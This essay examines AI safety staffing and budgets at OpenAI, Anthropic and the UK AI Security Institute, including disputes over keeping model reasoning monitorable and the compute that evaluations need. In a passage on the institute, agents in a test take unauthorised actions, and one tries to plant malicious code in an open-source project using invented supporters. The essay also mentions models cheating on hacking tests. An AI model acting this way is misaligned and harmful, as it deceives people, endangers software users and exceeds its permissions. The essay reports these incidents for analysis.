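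According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, called Robinson's main criticism correct but thought the old practices had been good enough for the models of 2025. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended the policy of releasing models early and learning from their use. He argued that if building much bigger models had become too dangerous, the company had discovered this through that policy.

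Robinson wrote part of OpenAI's rules, which put him in a better position than most to change the company from the inside. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he considered staying to fight for a different approach but thought the company's pace made this nearly impossible. His account suggests that writing the rules gave him little influence over the schedule.

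### Three dismissals

At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said they had not shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI had punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's new monitoring system reads this text when it can. Some designs could let models reason more internally, which might make them more capable but would leave much less to read. In August Balesni and several colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to use designs that hide the reasoning. This would have required hardly any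 money or compute, but OpenAI might have had to give up a better model.

Balesni also discussed the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, who had written a similar one. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised the discussion and that he removed company secrets first. On 1 September The Information published a story about how Astra worked, and OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt denies giving the story to The Information.

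Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work, had asked OpenAI to remove it, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake.

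OpenAI disputes that safety had anything to do with the dismissals. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it told the broadcaster NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not approved for such conversations but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". An employer may have good legal reasons not to publish its evidence against former staff, but without that evidence outsiders can't tell which side is right.

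The case does show how much some safety staff care about a professional community outside the company. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on reading models' reasoning, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Wang was among more than a thousand employees of AI companies who signed a letter calling for slower development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of all staff at frontier developers, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A larger budget at OpenAI would not have given these people what they were asking for.

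Niskanen's official depends on the sponsor for salary, reputation and power. Researchers like these get part of their reputation from colleagues at other companies and nonprofits, who may also offer them their next job. This makes them harder to silence and more likely to report bad news. It also gives their employer a reason to worry about its secrets, especially when the same information matters for both safety and competition. A model's design, for example, matters to competitors and also determines how much of the model's reasoning people can read. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access much like its own employees have, but it too tells employees not to share model designs with METR.

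Outside loyalties can also distort a researcher's judgement. Someone whose friends all expect a catastrophe may overestimate the danger and find it easier to justify breaking a rule. Nothing in the public accounts shows that this happened here. An employer who suspects this will probably give safety staff less information, which will make them worse at finding dangers.

In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside ones. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed. The three also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which may matter more than the company's general agreement. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties.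 If employees don't know what they may say, their safest choice is to say nothing, and an evaluator working in OpenAI's office could then learn less than METR learned from Korbak.

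## Anthropic's safety staff and the question of who counts

OpenAI hired its last head of Preparedness from Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI to start a more safety-focused company. Anthropic should be the frontier developer most likely to give its safety staff what they ask for, but outsiders don't know how many safety staff it has.

### How many people

In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist tried to find out how many people worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies wouldn't say, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the column, which Mint republished, the firm found that 373 of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3 percent, worked full time on safety. Of those 373, 119 worked at Anthropic.

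Anthropic replied that this figure "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce the risks of advanced AI, because safety is part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said the figures for their companies were too low, but none of the three provided an alternative figure.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which reward people, often outsiders, for reporting flaws. It also must have missed employees who don't describe their work online.

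Even with better data, researchers would have to decide what to count. An engineer who spends four days a week building a product and one day making it harder to misuse could count as one safety employee, a fifth of one or none. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If each of them spent 5 percent of their time on safety, that would equal the work of 265 full-time employees, more than twice Glass.ai's count, but a search of job titles would miss it.

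Anthropic's answer may well be true, but as with OpenAI's scattered Preparedness specialists, it's almost impossible to check from outside. If 5,000 employees halved the time they spend on safety because a launch was near, outsiders would see no departures or changes in job titles.

Anthropic could make its claim easier to check. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how the company examined Slack messages and other internal records to estimate how much of its research was being done by AI. It could estimate how much staff time goes to safety in much the same way, and let an outsider check a sample.

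Even an exact count would not show whether Anthropic has enough safety staff. The columnist noted that one person was the main author of Anthropic's long set of moral guidelines for its model Claude, and that a core team of about a dozen did most of Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. The columnist presented these as signs that companies assign few people to work they publicise heavily, but they are also examples of a few people doing important work.

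### What Anthropic has said about money and compute

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to describe its business and finances to investors in a prospectus. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that the draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns on it were unclear. It also told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

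Money is probably the least scarce of the three. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. At $1 million each, the 119 people Glass.ai found would cost less than a thousandth of that per year. A manager who refuses a safety team another researcher is more likely worried about losing that person from a product team, or about the compute they would use.

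Anthropic has published one figure for compute, in its September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety. The share was about 12 percent for the AI-driven part of that work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic called these estimates conservative and said that some safety research needs human expertise more than compute.

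The 6 percent is a share of Anthropic's research compute, not of all its compute, much of which runs Claude for customers. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If half of this went to research, and the July week was typical, safety received about $270 million of it. If all of it went to research, safety received $537 million.

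Either amount would be far more than the salaries of 119 people over the same period, but neither shows whether safety staff get too much or too little. The week measured may have been unusual, and the total depends on which experiments Anthropic chose to count as safety. A list of experiments that safety staff proposed but could not run would be better evidence, but Anthropic has not published one.

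### Moving engineers and delaying training

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further changes in an essay. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

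The latest transfer alone involved about 2 percent of Anthropic's employees, almost as many people as Glass.ai had counted as safety staff at the whole company in March. Whether it nearly doubled Anthropic's safety staff depends on who counts as safety staff. The August transfer is even harder to classify, since reliability can simply mean keeping Claude running for paying customers.

How long they stay also matters. Anthropic's extra safety work will take about 12 person-years if 100 engineers return to their old teams after six weeks, and 100 person-years every year if they stay.

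Amodei also postponed the start of training for the next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said he would extend the delay if safety progress was too slow. The company paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The six-week delay probably costs much more than the staff. At $1 million a year each, one hundred engineers cost about $12 million for six weeks. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If starting six weeks late eventually costs the company even 5 percent of six weeks' revenue, it loses almost $400 million. The loss could be larger, because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and customers can switch. If the evaluator METR is right that Anthropic now improves its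 models about twice as fast as a year earlier, six weeks of progress now equals about twelve weeks of progress then.

Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. That is compatible with its statement that no incident prompted the decision, if the company was worried about a future theft or failure. But OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed the whole industry by then, so Anthropic was not quite acting before anything had gone wrong.

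After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety researchers can use the model during that period, once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait.

These are large concessions, but they don't show that Anthropic's safety teams can get what they want. Amodei announced the transfers and the delay as his own company-wide decisions, and he has not said what the safety teams requested. They may have wanted a longer delay than the six weeks they got, or expected a shorter one.

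### Why 18,000 fixes can be a misleading number

In the same essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nobody could produce a comparable number for alignment research. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that rewarding the measurable part of a job can lead employees to take time from the rest.

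Suppose a team has ten units of effort to divide between security fixes, a, and alignment research, b. The harm that x units of either kind of work prevent is

V(x) = 10x − x²/2,

so the first units are worth most. The team cares about preventing harm. Without any special reward, it splits its effort evenly.

The sponsor then offers a reward s for each unit of effort on security fixes, which it can count. It offers nothing for research because it can't tell good research from bad. The team now shifts its effort until one more unit is equally attractive in either use:

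10 − a + s = 10 − b.

Since a + b = 10, this gives a = 5 + s/2 and b = 5 − s/2.

| Reward per unit of fixes | Effort on fixes | Effort on research | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 71 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

With the largest reward, the team makes twice as many fixes but prevents a third less harm. A sponsor who saw only the number of fixes would think the team had improved greatly.

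Holmström and Milgrom didn't conclude that employers should never reward what they can measure. If we leave out the role of luck in measured results, their formula for the best reward is

s = B₁ − kB₂.

B₁ is the value of one more unit of effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and k is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains. In the example, total effort is fixed, so k is 1. At the even split, one more unit of effort on either task is worth 5, so the best reward is 5 − 5 = 0. If the reward also makes people work harder, k is less than 1 and some reward is worthwhile.

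There is no public evidence that Anthropic pays staff for each problem they fix. But staff can also be rewarded with a promotion, or with a mention in an essay by the chief executive that investors will read. A sponsor has another reason to favor security, because it protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are among Anthropic's most valuable property. Better alignment research may mostly benefit people who own no part of the company. So Anthropic could put too much effort into security and too little into alignment, even if everyone there cares about both.

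The 18,000 figure does not measure how serious the issues were. Amodei said it was typical of what companies were finding now that AI could search for flaws, so much of the increase may come from easier searching. The fixes may still have been worth making, since an AI agent or a thief needs only one serious flaw. Some of the work may also help alignment researchers. For example, a more secure computing cluster makes it safer to test a misaligned model. k could then be negative, and rewarding security would increase both kinds of work.

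One remedy in Holmström and Milgrom's model is to separate the jobs, so that some employees do the work the employer can measure and others do the rest without being paid by results. This is the "siloed" arrangement that Anthropic said it didn't have when it objected to Glass.ai's count. If the same engineer is responsible for both a product's launch and its safety, and her promotion depends on the launch, the model predicts that she will favor the launch over safety. Separation also has drawbacks, since specialists who arrive late can do less and ask for more. Anthropic has some dedicated safety teams too, so it may avoid the worst of both arrangements, but a company that only spread safety work among its other staff would run a considerable risk.

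### A week of testing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own launches, and Amodei was finishing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae, which retold a Bloomberg article, he told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared. Anthropic released the model slightly late, and Amodei called the delay painful.

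The tests could have changed how or when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL-2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached ASL-3, Anthropic would have had to add stronger protections before releasing it. If those protections weren't ready, it would have had to weaken the model or postpone the release further.

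It's tempting to call the warning excessive because the tests found so little. But the team had to decide before it knew the result. By April, Anthropic was expecting revenue of $2 billion a year, or about $38 million a week. Most of that would have kept coming in from existing models, so suppose the delay cost a tenth of a week's revenue, $3.8 million. Suppose also that a biological attack would cost $100 billion, and that the team saw a 10 percent chance that the model had reached ASL-3. The delay would then have been worth its cost if, for a model that really had, extra protections lowered the probability of an attack by at least

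3.8 million / (0.1 × 100 billion) = 0.00038,

or about 1 in 2,600. That seems plausible for a model that could significantly help a would-be attacker. If the delay had endangered the funding round, its cost would have been far higher, and the decision much harder to defend on these numbers.

If a team raises an alarm whenever it sees a 10 percent chance of danger, about nine out of ten alarms will turn out to involve no danger, even if every alarm was justified. Ten alarms in a row will all turn out that way about 35 percent of the time. So one reassuring result hardly counts against the team's judgement, but a long series of them would, especially if the team had called each danger likely.

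After the tests, the team reported that the model was safer than expected, and the delay ended. A unit that wanted more influence could have called the results inconclusive and asked for another week, and Amodei would have found it hard to refuse. The delay therefore looks much more like a reasonable precaution than an attempt to expand the team's role. But the story is flattering to Anthropic, and people there have less reason to tell reporters about warnings that the company ignored.

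### Does Anthropic profit from fear?

The safety team's warning hurt Anthropic's business, at least for a week. Many of Anthropic's critics think its public warnings help its business, but a company can gain from talking about danger while its own safety team struggles to get compute.

In October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused him of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture is when a company gets the rules written to suit itself.

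Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said something similar in September 2026, three days after Amodei called for slower AI development. Ferguson was discussing whether AI companies should get an antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate on safety. He thought they were asking for barriers that would keep out new competitors. "That sure sounds like moat digging," he said, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI's policy chief replied that the companies didn't need an exemption and that airlines had long worked together on safety.

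The accusation is economically plausible. If a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.14 percent of its recent annual revenue of $35 billion, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Warnings can also advertise a product, since a model that might be dangerous sounds powerful. Some safety research also improves what Anthropic sells, since Amodei has said that businesses want models they can understand and control (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025).

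Safety also helps Anthropic hire. In the November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei said many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then often become more interested in those practices. If this works, Anthropic makes its rivals safer while pursuing its own interest in hiring.

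Albergotti thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that they and Sacks really disagreed about the technology. He quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but called the company hypocritical for building what it warns about and making it seem acceptable for others to do the same. Sincerity alone can't answer the accusation, because people find it easy to believe things that help their employer.

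What Anthropic has given up is better evidence. It refused the US Department of War's demands over lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). It had sought the department's contracts, though, and these were worth at most $200 million. Anthropic also warned investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, but Sacks's attack had already shown that this one was real.

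The rules that Amodei wants would also restrict Anthropic more than a start-up. They would let regulators block the training of the most capable models, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have obeyed the rules. This doesn't fit Ferguson's account very well, since a company trying to keep out competitors would prefer rules that mostly burden smaller rivals. But a limit on the most capable models could still protect whichever company was ahead when it took effect.

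The delays are also evidence against the accusation, though less clear evidence than they first seem. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the postponement, according to WPXI. The company is worth around $1.3 trillion, so it gained roughly $200 billion, hundreds of times the cost of the delay estimated above. Share prices move for many reasons, and Amodei couldn't have counted on this rise. But it makes it hard to call the delay a sacrifice by shareholders, and Anthropic had told investors that "the market will reward" safe AI.

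In February 2026 Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Anthropic's warnings were only marketing, it would have made sense to keep the dramatic promise, which had not yet been much of a burden, and quietly break it later. Instead, Anthropic changed it openly and drew criticism. That makes the company look more honest, but it also weakens its safety teams, because they can no longer cite the rule when arguing about a launch.

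Some of those staff have been unhappy with what the company does and have made statements that do not look like marketing. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned that same month and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". While Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, publicly put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

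Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters, so outside shareholders can't force them to cut safety work or do more of it. The company argued in its prospectus that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed in using AI to build better AI, according to thezvi. Founders who believe both things could be sincere about safety and still refuse any request from their safety staff that would make Anthropic fall behind. The six-week delay didn't test this, because Amodei judged that Anthropic could absorb it. If the safety work isn't finished in January and a rival has released a better model by then, his staff may have to ask for more time when it is much harder to grant.

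## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models that others build. Unlike Anthropic's executives, who have to weigh every request from their safety staff against the needs of their next model, British ministers have no model to launch. In 2025 the government planned to cut AISI's budget slightly and then freeze it. In October 2026 it promised another £120 million, a few months after AISI published evidence that good tests need far more compute than most testers allow.

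### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million, and that November it became the AI Safety Institute. The government promised to keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. They said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, but that its existing work would not change.

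The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, so the ministers who fund it can also reorganise it. The funding figures reported for it in the news cover very different periods.

| Sum | Period |
|---|---|
| £100 million | Start-up money from 2023 |
| £66 million | One year, 2025–26 |
| £240 million | Four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30, at £60 million a year |
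| £120 million extra | No period given in the Treasury's announcement of October 2026 |

The second and third figures come from spending plans published in October, in which DSIT (2025) describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations". The fall from £66 million to £60 million is a 9 percent cut, and if prices rise by 2 percent a year, the 2029–30 budget will buy 16 percent less than the 2025–26 budget did. The same plans more than double the yearly budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, from £184 million to £400 million, so DSIT was not short of money for everything.

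The extra £120 million would raise the yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million if it is spread over the three financial years from April 2027, or to £90 million if it also has to cover 2026–27.

DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff. The institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what frontier developers pay. It has also advertised priority access to public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion, but that sum is not the institute's budget, and other researchers use the computers too. The computers are little help in testing the most capable closed models, because developers don't share the weights.

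The institute needs developers' permission to test models before release, and a larger budget doesn't guarantee it. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had finished, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had since worked with the White House to keep the institute's access. If those talks had failed, the institute could have had no new models to test before release, even with £100 million a year.

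### The October 2026 security package

The Treasury announced the extra money on 24 October, four days before the Budget, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute was one of several bodies to benefit.

| Body | Money | Task |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Test AI models and develop technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab | Use AI to detect biological threats, and develop medical countermeasures |
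| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Build AI agents that defend against cyberattacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents |

The last item comes from Professional Security (2026), which also reports that the vulnerability centre will be part of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The five items total £455 million, of which the institute gets about a quarter.

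The biosecurity lab overlaps with the institute less than its name suggests. The institute tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, while the lab will use models to spot and track outbreaks. But both will need some of the same scarce biologists.

The vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield look much more alike. SecurityWeek describes the Shield as teams of AI agents that find weaknesses, fix them and contain breaches, and the centre will also use AI to find weaknesses. The institute does a little of this work too. In July 2026 it published a case study on using AI models to find faults in its own research platform.

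The agentic security unit is closest to the institute's main work, because the institute already studies how agents misbehave and has had an incident of its own. In July 2026 it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with real internet access and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real projects or people, spread across 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to support it, but the project's maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm. It told the software platform GitHub before publishing its report and helped GitHub notify the affected users, according to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*.

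This is a good reason for a separate unit, because the institute should not be the only British body able to investigate an incident it caused. Niskanen would have welcomed some duplication anyway, but a sponsor can compare two bodies only if they do similar work and report it in similar terms. The Treasury's announcement doesn't say how the new bodies will divide their tasks.

The biosecurity lab will also receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to spend on their models. Some coverage makes this sound like cash, such as LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, which describes the lab as backed by up to £200 million from the two companies. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only with the company that issued them. Even so, they are worth up to twice what the government is putting into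 the lab and about as much as the institute spends in three years.

The government now has a lab that depends on credits from two companies and an institute that tests the same companies' models. The institute receives none of the credits, but a minister who wants the companies to renew them may be less keen to publicise an embarrassing test result. Nothing so far suggests that this has happened.

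### What the institute found about cheap tests

Most evaluations limit how much work a model can do on each task, usually by capping the number of tokens it can use. If a model runs out before finishing, the tester records a failure, even though the model might have succeeded with more tokens.

The institute first reported this problem in March 2026, after running cybersecurity tests with Irregular, a private testing firm. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the institute's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

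In July 2026 the institute extended the claim to other subjects. Its researchers give the technical details in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five public benchmarks. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task. When its record of earlier work grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from that. In half the runs the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half it was told only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition.

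| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Institute's limit | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

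The gains on the two software benchmarks start from the top of the usual range. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models.

The strongest results come from the institute's own cybersecurity tests, which used limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. In a longer exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

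The institute also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model can complete 80 percent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* says that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the best current models' horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so testing with the lower limit had also made progress look slower. With the higher limit, the trend over the past year is about 60 percent steeper.

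The institute's summary for general readers makes the software results sound more dramatic than the paper does. It reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25 percent when the limit went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But many testers already allow more than 1 million tokens, and the paper finds that raising the limit beyond the top of the usual range adds almost nothing. The summary also says that TerminalBench scores keep rising at ten times the usual limit, which is true only if "the usual limit" means the bottom of that range. Both documents are accurate, but a minister who read only the summary would probably overestimate how wrong existing software tests are.

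### A measurement with no natural stopping point

It is hard to say when a tester has spent enough if spending more keeps revealing more capability. In the institute's hypothetical example, a model solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is a gain of 5.4 percentage points for each doubling of tokens. The institute reported that runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average. The table extends this example, assuming that the pattern continues, that costs rise in proportion to the limit, and that the institute makes five attempts at each of its 71 hacking tasks.

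| Token limit per attempt | Success rate | Cost of testing one model | Extra cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $142 | – |
| 50 million | 30% | $3,550 | $136 |
| 100 million | 35% | $7,100 | $660 |
| 400 million | 46% | $28,400 | $1,980 |
| 1.6 billion | 57% | $113,600 | $7,910 |

Testers can always raise a model's score by another point, but each point takes more compute than the last. Once a model solves every task, they can write harder ones. They can also use the same compute differently. On HealthBench, longer attempts gained almost nothing, but splitting the same total budget into ten separate attempts and counting the best one raised the pass rate from 50 to 78 percent. So even when scores stop rising with longer attempts, that doesn't prove testers have found everything the model can do.

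The institute tells ministers that cheap tests understate the danger, and it would also receive the money for expensive ones. This would suit a budget maximiser very well. Less than four months before the Budget, MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quoted the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

But the claim may be true, and other people can check much of it. Five of the seven sets of tests are based on public benchmarks, the models are commercial products, and the institute gives away Inspect, the software it used to run the tests. Irregular found the same pattern with its own tasks, although it sells tests and so also has an interest in longer ones. The hacking tasks, which provide the strongest evidence, are private, so outsiders would have to build their own.

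The institute also published results that weaken the case for more spending, such as HealthBench. In March it pointed out that results from the evaluator METR suggested the pattern might not hold for all software tasks. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report in which the institute criticised many tests of whether AI models secretly pursue their own aims for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The institute would have had little reason to publish that report if it only wanted to alarm its sponsor.

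The example also shows that long tests are cheap by government standards. Testing 30 models at 1.6 billion tokens per attempt would cost about $3.4 million. If every run cost nearly $60, as the most expensive runs in March did, instead of $10, the total would be about $20 million. Spread over the more than two years the institute took to test its first 30 models, even $20 million would be a modest part of its spending. Longer tasks need more tokens, and staff have to build the tests and watch the agents, but the finding alone can't explain a request for £120 million.

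The institute is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra compute stops helping models solve harder tasks. This would work for a benchmark on which models level off, but on the hacking tasks all ten models were still improving at the compute limit.

Irregular suggested another rule, which is to find the token limit with the lowest cost per success. In the example above, if every attempt uses its whole allowance, that limit is about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds 8 percent of the time. A tester who stopped there would not learn that the model can reach 30 percent. The rule does better on hard tasks that no model solves cheaply, but it mainly measures what is economical for an attacker, and a hostile government might pay far more per success.

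The success rate matters because of the decisions it affects. Doubling the limit again may change nothing if a model has already done well enough to need stronger safeguards, but it could be the institute's best use of money that year if the model falls just short.

### Outputs and outcomes

The institute produces plenty of work. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years. In July 2026 alone, it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, and estimated that the best openly available models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nine AISI staff in its secretariat.

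DSIT also treats outputs as achievements. In its annual report, it calls publishing the Trends Report a key achievement of the year. It places the institute's work under a goal called "technology you can trust" and measures progress towards that goal by the share of adults who say they have recently seen potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which was 68 percent in the summer of 2025. Closing the institute that spring would almost certainly not have changed the figure.

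In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had strengthened their products after the institute's testers found ways round the safeguards. Outsiders can check such fixes by repeating the attack, but it is harder to tell how much harm the fixes prevented, or whether the companies' own red teams would soon have found the same faults. The companies also decide which fixes to announce, and they are unlikely to publicise those they declined to make.

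Official scrutiny has dealt with other questions. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee worried that some developers were not giving the institute access to their models before release, and it wanted the government to name them. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, noted in its *Overview Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (December 2025) that the department was still working out how to measure its priority outcomes. The overview also shows that one senior official was responsible for both the institute and the government's efforts to promote AI.

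Neither the committee's complaint nor an overview of a whole department is a study of whether the institute is worth what it costs. An auditor could do such a study for at least part of the institute's work by taking every serious fault it reported to a developer in one year, finding out what the developer did about each, and asking an independent expert to repeat the attacks.

### Why the budget grew

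The institute's ambition is one possible explanation for the extra £120 million, and its research on token limits certainly gave it a good argument for more money. But a powerful budget maximiser would hardly have accepted a cut in 2025 followed by a four-year freeze. The institute's requests in either year are not public, so it may have been just as ambitious in 2025 but less successful.

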